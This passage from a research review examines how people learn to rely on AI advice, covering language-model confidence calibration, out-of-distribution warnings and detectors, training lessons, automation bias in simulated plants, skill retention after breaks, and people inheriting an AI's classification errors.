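Language models show a similar pattern between easy and hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models and found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. They guessed the person's age at death and stated their confidence that the guess was within a certain number of years. With a 20-year margin, average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance of being within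 it was 92.0%. With a one-year margin, confidence was 34.2% and the true chance was 9.6%.

Suppose a user sees only the easy version and learns to correct for the underconfidence by raising the bias in Li and Steyvers' formula, leaving the slope at 1. If we treat the averages as single questions, the right bias is about 1.0. On the hard version, the same rule turns a stated 34.2% into 59%, which is much further from the actual accuracy of 9.6%. A user who had seen both versions could have learned a steeper slope of about 2.3 and a bias of about −0.8, which fit both versions. The first user's rule fails on the hard version because they saw too narrow a range of questions to learn a better one.

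This problem may be smaller in newer models. On the lifespan test, the five that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models averaged 53.5% confidence and scored 54.2%, while the other six averaged 66.5% confidence and scored 52.8%. All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier.

Changing the subject or the language can also affect how a user should read an AI's confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) reports a method for training language models to state their confidence on maths problems. The training also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but calibration on new kinds of question remained difficult. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found signs that the relation between the probability a model assigns to its words and its agreement with its own repeated answers varies between datasets. A rule for reading word probabilities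 could therefore mislead a user who moves between subjects, even with the same model.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies trained people on one lasting relation between an AI's confidence and its accuracy and then tested them on another. Dhuliawala and colleagues come closest, but their participants had only ten questions to learn from before the relation changed, and the change lasted at most nine questions. Participants also kept seeing results during the change, and no group saw confidently wrong answers from the start.

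A comparison group with no earlier training matters, because people who saw the reversed score in Li and Steyvers' experiment did worse than guessing in the first ten rounds, even though no earlier training had misled them. Li and Steyvers say that transfer remains unexplored.

Their fitted values still allow a rough prediction, using the average bias and slope at round 50. A person who switched from the underconfident score to the overconfident one after 50 rounds, and got no more results, would accept about 87% of the AI's wrong answers. Newcomers to the overconfident score accepted 62% in their first ten rounds, and people who had practised with it accepted 19% in their last ten. A person who switched the other way would accept only about 19% of the AI's right answers.

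This prediction assumes that people would keep applying the old rule, and the model matched only 75% of participants' decisions. People might also notice that the scores had become much higher or lower overall and start to doubt their rule. They wouldn't have that clue if the AI gave the same range of scores on unfamiliar inputs but got more of them wrong.

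## Warnings and lessons about unfamiliar inputs

To help people notice unfamiliar inputs, the system can compare each input with its training data and show a warning when they look different. A lesson beforehand can also prepare people to spot such inputs themselves. Either approach succeeds only if people accept fewer of the AI's wrong answers without giving up too many of its right ones. The sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiment failed this test because it slightly lowered people's acceptance of both.

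### Marking the unusual cases

In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust an AI's numerical predictions for familiar inputs (inliers) and unfamiliar ones (outliers). The best adjustment was larger for outliers, but participants adjusted both by similar amounts. Participants who saw both kinds of input made final predictions 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than participants who saw only one kind.

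General caution can't fix this, as an invented example shows. A shop's sales forecast is 5 units too low in ordinary weeks and 25 too low in holiday weeks, which were missing from the training data. A manager who always adds 15 units is 10 too high in ordinary weeks and 10 too low in holiday weeks. If she trusts the forecast less and always adds 25, she is exactly right in holiday weeks but 20 too high in ordinary ones. If the two kinds of week are equally common, her average error is 10 units for any fixed adjustment between 5 and 25. She can only do better by adding different amounts in the two kinds of week.

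In a second experiment, the researchers warned participants when an input's features made it an outlier. This reduced the distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%. Marking the inliers instead, which they call an endorsement, reduced it by 28%, and doing both reduced it by 49%. General distrust of the AI probably wouldn't produce gains this large, because it would move people too far from the AI's predictions on inliers.

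Participants' predictions were still less accurate than the best ones. If the unaided group in the second experiment did as badly as the unaided group in the first, the errors of people with both kinds of mark would still have been 24% to 41% larger than those of people who saw only one kind of input. People can know that a case is unusual without knowing how much to correct for it.

Warnings and endorsements together worked better than warnings alone, even though an endorsement adds no information if the system warns about every outlier. Any case without a warning must then be an inlier. Participants may not have known that the system warned about every outlier, or may not have drawn any conclusion from a missing warning.

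### Short lessons in machine learning

In a 2022 experiment, Chiang and Yin gave some laypeople a tutorial on machine learning, varying its scope and whether it was interactive, and gave others no tutorial. Participants then made decisions with a model's help on familiar and unfamiliar cases. Among people who were relatively good at the task themselves, those who had taken a tutorial over-relied on the model less in unfamiliar cases. Among people who were poor at the task, no version of the tutorial changed their reliance on the model.

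This difference may not mean the lesson failed, because people who are poor at the task may still do better by following the model on unfamiliar cases. A lesson that made everyone reject the model would reduce over-reliance in both groups but make the weaker group's decisions worse.

### Debugging an AI

In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju tested a more hands-on lesson. Their 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews came from real guests or from people who had never stayed at the hotel. For each review, they answered alone, saw an AI's verdict with the ten most influential words highlighted, and then gave a final answer. They judged ten reviews this way before the lesson and ten after. The AI was right on eight in each set, and participants were not told the correct answers.

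For the lesson, 177 participants debugged the AI on eight further reviews. They corrected the highlights, said whether the AI's verdict was right, and then learned the answer and which highlights they had missed. The other 57 judged the same eight reviews in the usual way, without being told the answers. The researchers varied the order of the debugging tasks, and one group started with reviews the AI had judged wrongly. The table shows averages for the participants who debugged the AI.

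| Measure | All debuggers, before | After | Wrong verdicts first, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 38% | 30% | 43% | 29% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 64% | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Final answers correct | 67% | 63% | 68% | 63% |

After debugging, people accepted correct advice less often and, if anything, wrong advice slightly more often (39% versus 36%). The figures for wrong advice are very uncertain because each person saw only two wrong verdicts in each set of ten.

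The lesson may not have caused these changes. He and colleagues compared the changes in reliance across all four groups, including the one that did no debugging, and found no significant difference. Sessions lasted 51 minutes on average instead of the planned 30, so participants may simply have been tired by the second set.

Teaching these participants more caution was also a mistake, because they already relied on the AI too little. They adopted its answer in only 31% of disagreements, and thought it was right on about six reviews in ten. Across all groups and both sets, they were right 64% of the time, and accepting every AI verdict would have raised that by 16 points. A lesson on an AI's weaknesses can still help people who rely on it too much.

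The examples also gave a misleading picture of the AI's accuracy. Its verdict was wrong on four of the eight debugging reviews, compared with one in five elsewhere. An AI that is right 80% of the time would get four or more of eight cases wrong only about 6% of the time, so anyone who took the lesson as a fair sample had good reason to trust the AI less. It isn't clear that participants drew this conclusion, because the debuggers' average estimate of the AI's score fell only from 6.0 to 5.9 out of ten. A lesson on how an AI fails has to include failures, but including many makes them look common. Telling people that the lesson overrepresents mistakes might prevent this.

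All the reviews came from the same dataset, so the experiment can't show whether debugging prepares people for unfamiliar inputs.

### Cues for people who rely too much

A system can also warn people only when they seem to be over-trusting it. Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, had 116 people inspect roads for potholes with a simulated drone. The drone's automatic inspection became less reliable in some weather, and participants chose between using it and inspecting by hand. When someone kept using the automatic inspection where they would have done better by hand, the system showed a cue to reconsider. Simple cues significantly improved people's choices during these periods.

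This avoids warning people who have already taken over. But it requires information about how well the system is performing in the current weather and how well the person would do instead. The researchers could build that information into a simulator, but a real system would have to estimate it.

### How many warnings are right

Warnings about unfamiliar inputs depend on a detector, software that judges whether an input is unlike the training data. If 50 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest gives 40 true warnings (0.8 × 50) and 95 false ones (0.1 × 950). Only about 30% of its warnings (40 of 135) are correct.

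People who obey these warnings may do worse than people who ignore them. In the example near the start, the AI is right on 85% of familiar cases and 55% of unfamiliar ones, and a person alone is right on 65% of both. Someone who always follows the AI gets 835 of the 1,000 cases right. If they decide the flagged cases alone, their accuracy rises by 10 percentage points on the 40 unfamiliar ones, which adds 4 right answers. But it falls by 20 points on the 95 familiar ones, which loses 19, so they get 820 right in total.

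In general, deciding the flagged cases alone helps only if

*p*(*h* − *u*) > (1 − *p*)(*k* − *h*)

where *p* is the share of warnings that are right, *h* is the person's accuracy, and *k* and *u* are the AI's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar cases. With the numbers above, *p* must be over two thirds. To get there while still catching 80% of unfamiliar cases, the detector could flag no more than about 2% of familiar ones.

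At 30%, the warnings would be worth obeying only if the AI did far worse on unfamiliar cases, with an accuracy below about 18%. The result can also change if people respond to a warning by checking more carefully instead of ignoring the AI. If they keep the AI's answer unless they find a mistake, false warnings mainly waste their time.

Cues like Okamura and Yamada's have the same problem, and their warnings can be least reliable for the people who need the least help. In the example, if a careful person spots half of the 40 detected cases unaided and takes over, a system that warns only people who are still following the AI gives that person 20 true warnings and up to 95 false ones.

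### Detectors for health screening

Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021), in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, measured how well real detectors identify unfamiliar inputs. They tested three models, which classify skin lesions, lung sounds and signs of Parkinson's disease, on inputs unlike their training data. The skin model labelled photographs of faces as vascular lesions, and the lung model labelled ordinary sounds such as talking and laughter as crackles or wheezes.

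One of the detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. Inside a neural network, each input becomes a list of numbers, *f*(*x*), and the training examples of one class, such as melanoma, form a cloud of points. If *μ* is the centre of the cloud and the matrix Σ describes its spread, the squared distance of a new input from the cloud is

*D*² = (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − *μ*)

The detector finds the nearest cloud and flags the input if the distance is too great. Because Σ records which numbers tend to rise together, the detector can catch odd combinations of ordinary values. For example, if height and weight have a correlation of 0.8, a person 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a distance of 1.6. A person equally tall but 1.5 standard deviations below the average weight has a distance of 4.7. A check that each value lies within the range of the training data would accept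 both people.

The table shows how the detector performed when its threshold was set so that 95% of familiar inputs triggered no warning. The last column assumes, as before, that 50 cases in 1,000 are unfamiliar. Accuracy is missing for inputs without matching labels.

| Model (accuracy on familiar inputs) | Unfamiliar input | Model's accuracy | Caught by the detector | Warnings that would be right |
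|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions (92%) | Lesion images from another collection | 74% | 10% | 10% |
| Skin lesions (92%) | Photographs of faces | – | 100% | 51% |
| Lung sounds (79%) | Recordings from another stethoscope | 2% | 46% | 32% |
| Lung sounds (79%) | Sounds from YouTube videos | – | 98% | 51% |
| Parkinson's disease (82%) | Healthy people imitating patients | 27% | 98% | 51% |

Even when the detector catches every unfamiliar input, about half its warnings are false, because it also flags 5% of the 950 familiar inputs. That is about 48 false warnings, almost as many as there are unfamiliar inputs.

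The detector caught faces reliably, but people using a skin-lesion app can see for themselves that a photo of a face is the wrong input. It caught only a tenth of the lesion images from the other collection. Few laypeople could tell these images from the familiar ones, and the model's accuracy fell by 18 points on them. A second detector, which compares patterns of correlation between features, caught 26% of these images. A third, based on the model's raw output scores, caught 14% of them and none of the faces. Park and colleagues describe unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data as difficult for all the detectors they tested.

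### Showing people the score

Park and colleagues then turned the detector's output into a score from 0 to 100, scaled so that about 95% of familiar inputs would get 90 or more. They showed 192 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk simulated screening results, half with the score and half without. Each participant judged 24 results, covering images, sounds and movement data, and said how much they trusted each one and whether they would make a medical decision based on it. The interface always gave the model's accuracy as 90%.

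People trusted results with a high score, which indicated a familiar input, more than results shown without a score, and they trusted results with a low score less. The effect was larger for high scores (0.475 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum) than for low ones (0.317). The effect on willingness to make a medical decision was smaller, at 0.200 for high scores and 0.158 for low ones.

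This is the pattern we would want, but the researchers measured only stated trust and intentions, so we don't know how many right and wrong results people would have accepted. Familiar inputs always came with high scores and unfamiliar ones with low scores, but a real detector's scores on lesion images from another collection did not always follow this pattern. Park and colleagues suggest randomising the score in future work, which would help show how much people respond to the score rather than the input.

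People may also misunderstand the number. The researchers called it a confidence score, but it measures how closely an input resembles the training data. A clear, familiar lung recording would usually score above 90, but the model is right on 79% of such recordings. Someone who reads a score of 95 as a 95% chance that the model is right would trust it too much on the inputs it was built for.

The researchers also tested whether people learned from the score to recognise unfamiliar inputs. After each type of data, participants picked which of five examples would get a high score. The overlap between their choices and the correct ones, measured as the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one, averaged 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data. Park and colleagues take this as evidence of learning, but nobody took the test without having seen the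 scores, and picking all five examples when three were correct would give an overlap of 0.60.

### What people learn about the warnings

People will also learn from how past warnings turned out. In the 1,000-case example, the AI is right on 76% of the flagged cases, since most of them are familiar and it gets some of the unfamiliar ones right. Anyone who takes a warning to mean that the AI is wrong will therefore judge about three in four warnings needless. To them, a warning about an unfamiliar case will look like a false alarm whenever the AI gets the case right, which it does more than half the time. Even someone who learns which cases really were unfamiliar has about a one in six chance that the first five warnings they see are all false.

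Ignoring the warnings is reasonable only for the current mix of cases, where the AI is right on 76% of flagged cases and the person on 65%. If half the cases become unfamiliar, perhaps because a hospital begins to serve a new group of patients, the same detector gives 400 true warnings and 50 false ones per 1,000 cases, so 89% of warnings are right. People who learned to dismiss warnings when 30% were right would keep dismissing them when they most need them. With these numbers, following the warnings becomes the better choice once more than one case in five is unfamiliar.

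A missing warning can also mislead. In the original mix, only 10 of the 865 cases without a warning are unfamiliar, so people could reasonably relax when no warning appears. If half the images came from another collection, then with the weaker detector for skin lesions, almost half of the images without a warning would be unfamiliar. A doctor who had learned to relax would check those images no more carefully than before.

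The number of warnings is a better sign of this kind of change than any single warning. With the detector from the example, a hospital should expect about 14 warnings per 100 cases when 5% of cases are unfamiliar, and 24 when 20% are. With the original mix, 24 or more warnings would occur by chance well under 1% of the time, so the hospital could notice the shift within 100 cases without knowing any correct answers. A shift would be much harder to notice with the skin-lesion detector. If the share of images from the other collection rose from 5% to 50%, warnings would rise only from about 5 to 8 per 100.

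## How long trained reliance lasts

A lesson about an AI is useful only if people still act on it when they need it. A doctor who learns that a tool misreads one kind of scan may see the next such scan a few days later, or after six months' leave. She may also have to read scans alone while the tool is out of service, and could then repeat any mistakes she has picked up from it.

Much of the evidence on delays comes from simulated industrial plants, in which an automatic system finds faults and recommends repairs while a person keeps the process running. These systems are simpler than modern AI, but their operators have the same choice as AI users between following a recommendation and checking it.

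### A week after training

When a system like this misses a fault, an operator who does nothing because no alarm sounded makes an omission error. When it raises an alarm but names the wrong cause, an operator who carries out the wrong repair because the system recommended it makes a commission error.

In one experiment, researchers trained 45 people on a simulated plant for three and a half hours. Some had a repair system that always worked, some had one that misdiagnosed faults, and the rest had one that missed them. A week later, they all took a three-hour test in which the system both misdiagnosed and missed faults. Over-reliance caused far more errors when the system misdiagnosed a fault than when it missed one. Over-reliance was very high when people who had trained with missed faults were given a wrong diagnosis.

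Those people had spent hours with a system that they knew could fail, but that experience didn't protect them from the other kind of failure. Perhaps they had learned to watch for faults that the system hadn't reported, and took an alarm as a sign that the system was working.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report a similar result from a smaller experiment with 24 people. During training, some participants saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. The first group later monitored the alarms more carefully and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors. Practice with failures therefore seems to teach people about the kinds of failure they practised on. Someone who has caught a chatbot's arithmetic mistakes may not be any quicker to doubt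 its legal references.

Practice with wrong recommendations may do more. In another experiment with 24 people, an aid advised operators on diagnosing and managing faults, and researchers recorded how much information each person checked to verify its advice. People who had experienced rare failures of the aid in training checked significantly more than the others. The amount of checking is a more sensitive measure than the number of errors, because a person who never checks makes no commission errors until the aid is wrong. Commission errors were linked to poor checking, but poor checking didn't always lead to such errors.

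*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, seems to contradict this. It concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to make errors by over-relying on an automated aid. But training can make people check more often without making them check every time. The researchers who ran the checking experiment also say that experiencing the aid's failures in training may not remove the risk completely.

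### Trust changes with new evidence

In the experiment with 45 people, the three kinds of training produced different levels of trust, but the differences disappeared during the test, while everyone was seeing the same failures. This new evidence probably outweighed what people had learned during the week, so the result doesn't show that they forgot it.

Another experiment separated the effects of past and current reliability more cleanly. Researchers trained 40 people for three hours on a simulated plant whose automation was either 100% or 50% reliable. They then split each training group between two-and-a-half-hour tests with automation that was either 100% or 60% reliable. The automation's reliability during training had no strong effect on performance or complacency. During the test, people performed worse and felt less confident when reliability was low, and grew complacent when it was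 high.

This suggests that people can adapt when a system's reliability changes. But with about 20 people trained at each level, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between groups only if it was large, about 0.9 standard deviations, and could easily have missed a moderate one. The operators also had to deal with the consequences when the automation failed. People who never find out whether an AI's advice was right have much less to learn from, so their old level of reliance could last longer.

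The effects of good and bad experiences may not last equally long. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than good experience with it. This is consistent with how slowly people's bets recovered after an AI had been confidently wrong.

### Eight months without practice

Some jobs require skills that people may go a long time without using, such as shutting down a plant or making repairs on a spacecraft. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 people on a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Some learned procedures to follow, while others learned how the system worked. They took a one-hour test, and 17 of them took a second test eight months later, without practising in between. The type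 of training had little effect on how well people controlled the system.

That is weak evidence that the two kinds of training are equally good. With eight or nine people from each, the researchers could reliably have detected only a very large difference, about 1.4 standard deviations, in the second test. A third of the original group didn't return, and those who did may have been the ones who enjoyed the task or did well at it.

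The experiment was about skill, but skill affects how much a person should rely on an AI. In the example near the start, the AI is right on 55% of unfamiliar cases and the person on 65%, so the person should decide those cases alone. If eight months away lowers the person's accuracy to 50%, the AI will be more accurate on them. Someone who remembers the lesson perfectly and still decides those cases alone will then be 5 percentage points less accurate than if they had relied on the AI.

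People may also lose confidence during a break, whether or not they lose skill. They might then delegate more, as the less confident participants did in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, even if their opinion of the AI hasn't changed.

The AI may also have changed during the break, so it is reasonable to give its old record less weight. Suppose an assistant was right 90% of the time when someone last used it, and the average assistant is right 70% of the time. If there is an even chance that the developer has since replaced it with an average one, the returning user should expect 80% accuracy. Checking a few answers would help refine this estimate. If the first answer is wrong, the chance that the assistant has changed rises to 75%, and the user should expect 75% accuracy. If it is right, they should expect about 81%.

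### After the AI is switched off

People can also remember an AI's answers after they stop using it. This is a form of carry-over, though not strictly reliance, because there is no longer any advice to follow.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with invented tissue samples, each a grid of 2,500 dark and light cells. Participants decided whether each sample showed a fictitious disease based on which colour was more common. For about half of them, mostly dark meant disease, and for the others mostly light did. Everyone practised the rule first. A simulated AI then labelled the samples correctly, except that it always treated samples with 40% dark cells as mostly dark.

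In one experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with labels from an AI, ten of them wrong, and 99 people classified the same samples without labels. Both groups then classified 25 more samples without labels. The table shows how often each group misclassified the samples with 40% dark cells.

| Phase | Started with the AI | Never had the AI |
|---|---|---|
| First 60 samples | 35% | 6% |
| Next 25 samples, no AI for anyone | 18% | 5% |

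The gap between the groups was 29 points with the AI and 13 points after it was removed, so a little under half of its effect remained. Participants could have avoided these errors by looking at the samples, as the group without the AI did.

The carry-over was larger in an experiment in which 197 people each classified 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it. Those who started with the AI got 37% of the critical samples wrong while they had it, and 33% wrong after the researchers switched it off and told them so on the screen. The effect may have been larger because a quarter of the labels were wrong in this experiment, compared with a sixth in the other.

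Vicente and Matute report that errors did not fall significantly when the AI was switched off (p = 0.085). That p-value includes a correction for multiple comparisons, and without the correction it would be about 0.005. Errors probably fell somewhat, though most of them clearly remained.

The other half of the participants did their 40 samples alone first. Vicente and Matute expected this to protect them, because they would already know they could do the task when they started using the AI. They got 7% of the critical samples wrong alone and 37% wrong with the AI, the same as people who had started with it.

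### A new habit or a slow return to checking

Vicente and Matute offer two explanations for the errors that remained. People may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new rule from the AI. The researchers included samples in which exactly half the cells were dark, which help to tell these explanations apart. The original rule gave no answer for these samples, and the AI had never labelled one.

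The table shows how often people in the second experiment classified samples as mostly dark when they had no AI.

| Dark cells in the sample | Before any use of the AI | After 40 samples with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7% | 33% |
| 50% | 53% | 74% |
| 60% | 96% | 99% |

Carelessness alone should make people's answers more random. Here they moved in one direction, towards the AI's mistake, which suggests that people had changed where they drew the line between dark and light. The signal detection formulas used for the real and fake photographs give a similar answer. If we treat the 40% and 60% samples as the two things to tell apart, *d′* falls from about 3.2 to 2.8 and *c* moves from about −0.1 to −0.9. People could still see the difference nearly as well, but had become much readier to answer "mostly dark". (These figures come from group averages, so they are rough.)

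People also differed more than the averages show. If everyone had had the same 33% chance of getting each of the ten critical samples wrong, individual error rates would have had a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, but the actual figure was 38. Some people must have repeated the AI's mistake on most of these samples while others rarely did. About four in five participants said they had noticed some of the AI's mistakes, so noticing them wasn't enough to prevent the effect.

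Inherited errors bias experiments that treat the answer people give before seeing the advice as their own judgement. Someone who has worked with the AI before may have learned that answer from it. If the AI then gives the same wrong answer, researchers will count the match as coincidence and underestimate the AI's influence, especially on its most experienced users.

Vicente and Matute describe the influence as long-term, but they mention no break between the phases with and without the AI, and the phase without it lasted only 25 or 40 samples. Errors did not decline significantly across the 40 samples, so the habit didn't fade at once, but we can't tell from this whether it would have lasted until the next day.

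*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) also reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI systems become more biased themselves, in several kinds of task. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) reports that telling people an AI may make mistakes reduces how much of its bias they acquire. But the sceptical instruction in Peters and Scharlau's experiment made almost no difference, perhaps because the task was hard and people who doubted the advice had little other information to use. People who doubted the AI in Vicente and Matute's study could judge the samples by looking at them.

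### Habits at work

The same 2026 paper describes a case study by Kwong and colleagues, in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe that the clinicians had intuitively guessed the model's criteria. Doctors could therefore keep some of a good model's skill when they work without it, but they could also keep its errors about a particular group of patients.

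People can also lose a skill without noticing, because the system does the work. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an IT service firm whose managers decided to stop using a program that had seemed effective at automating the accounting of fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. How much knowledge the employees had lost became clear only after the program was gone, and the loss disrupted their daily work. This was ordinary business software, and a case study of one firm can't show how common the problem is, but it does show a harm that hour-long experiments would probably miss. The ten-minute periods of automation in the US Navy report caused no such loss of skill.

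An employee who has lost the skill to do a task alone has also lost the best way to check an AI's work on it. Managers who look only at the results while the system is working would not notice the loss.

### Few tests after a delay

Experiments on AI advice usually measure what people have learned soon after they learn it. The table compares some experiments in which people gained experience with a system and then faced something new.

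| Study | Earlier experience | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Twenty predictions | None |
| Bansal and colleagues | 75 boxes | None |
| Biswas and colleagues | Ten questions in each task | None |
| Dhuliawala and colleagues | Ten normal questions and up to nine confidently wrong answers | None |
| He and colleagues | Eight debugging reviews | None |
| Vicente and Matute | 40 or 60 samples | None |
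| Simulated plant, 45 people | Three and a half hours | One week |
| Sauer and colleagues | Extensive training | Eight months (skill only) |

All six experiments with AI advice took place within one session. They provide evidence about how people respond to a change minutes after learning, when they can still remember individual answers and have done nothing else in the meantime. The two experiments with a delay used simulated control systems.

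Some studies of chatbots cover longer periods, but they provide limited evidence about lasting reliance. The logs of people who moved to GPT-4 don't show whether those people believed the answers. Too few people used the parenting chatbot after Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment to show much about later reliance.

Mbelekani and Bengler say in *Systemizing Long-Term Research* that researchers have neglected automation's long-term effects on people's behavior, partly because such studies are difficult and expensive. They add that researchers struggle to define how long is long enough. For AI reliance, that depends on the job. A radiologist who reads scans every day might need a test after a weekend, while someone who uses an AI only for their annual tax return needs one after a year.

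Researchers who use delayed tests should also randomly assign people to different delays and test each person only once. If everyone took one test straight after training and another months later, the first test would give them extra practice, and the effect of the training might seem to last longer than it does.

These studies have to train extra people because some will drop out. If each person judges ten unfamiliar cases, the direct test described near the start would need 37 people per group to collect roughly 370 decisions. If a third of them fail to return, as in the eight-month experiment, researchers need to train at least 55 people per group. They would also need to compare the people who returned with those who didn't, since users who disliked the AI might be the least likely to come back.
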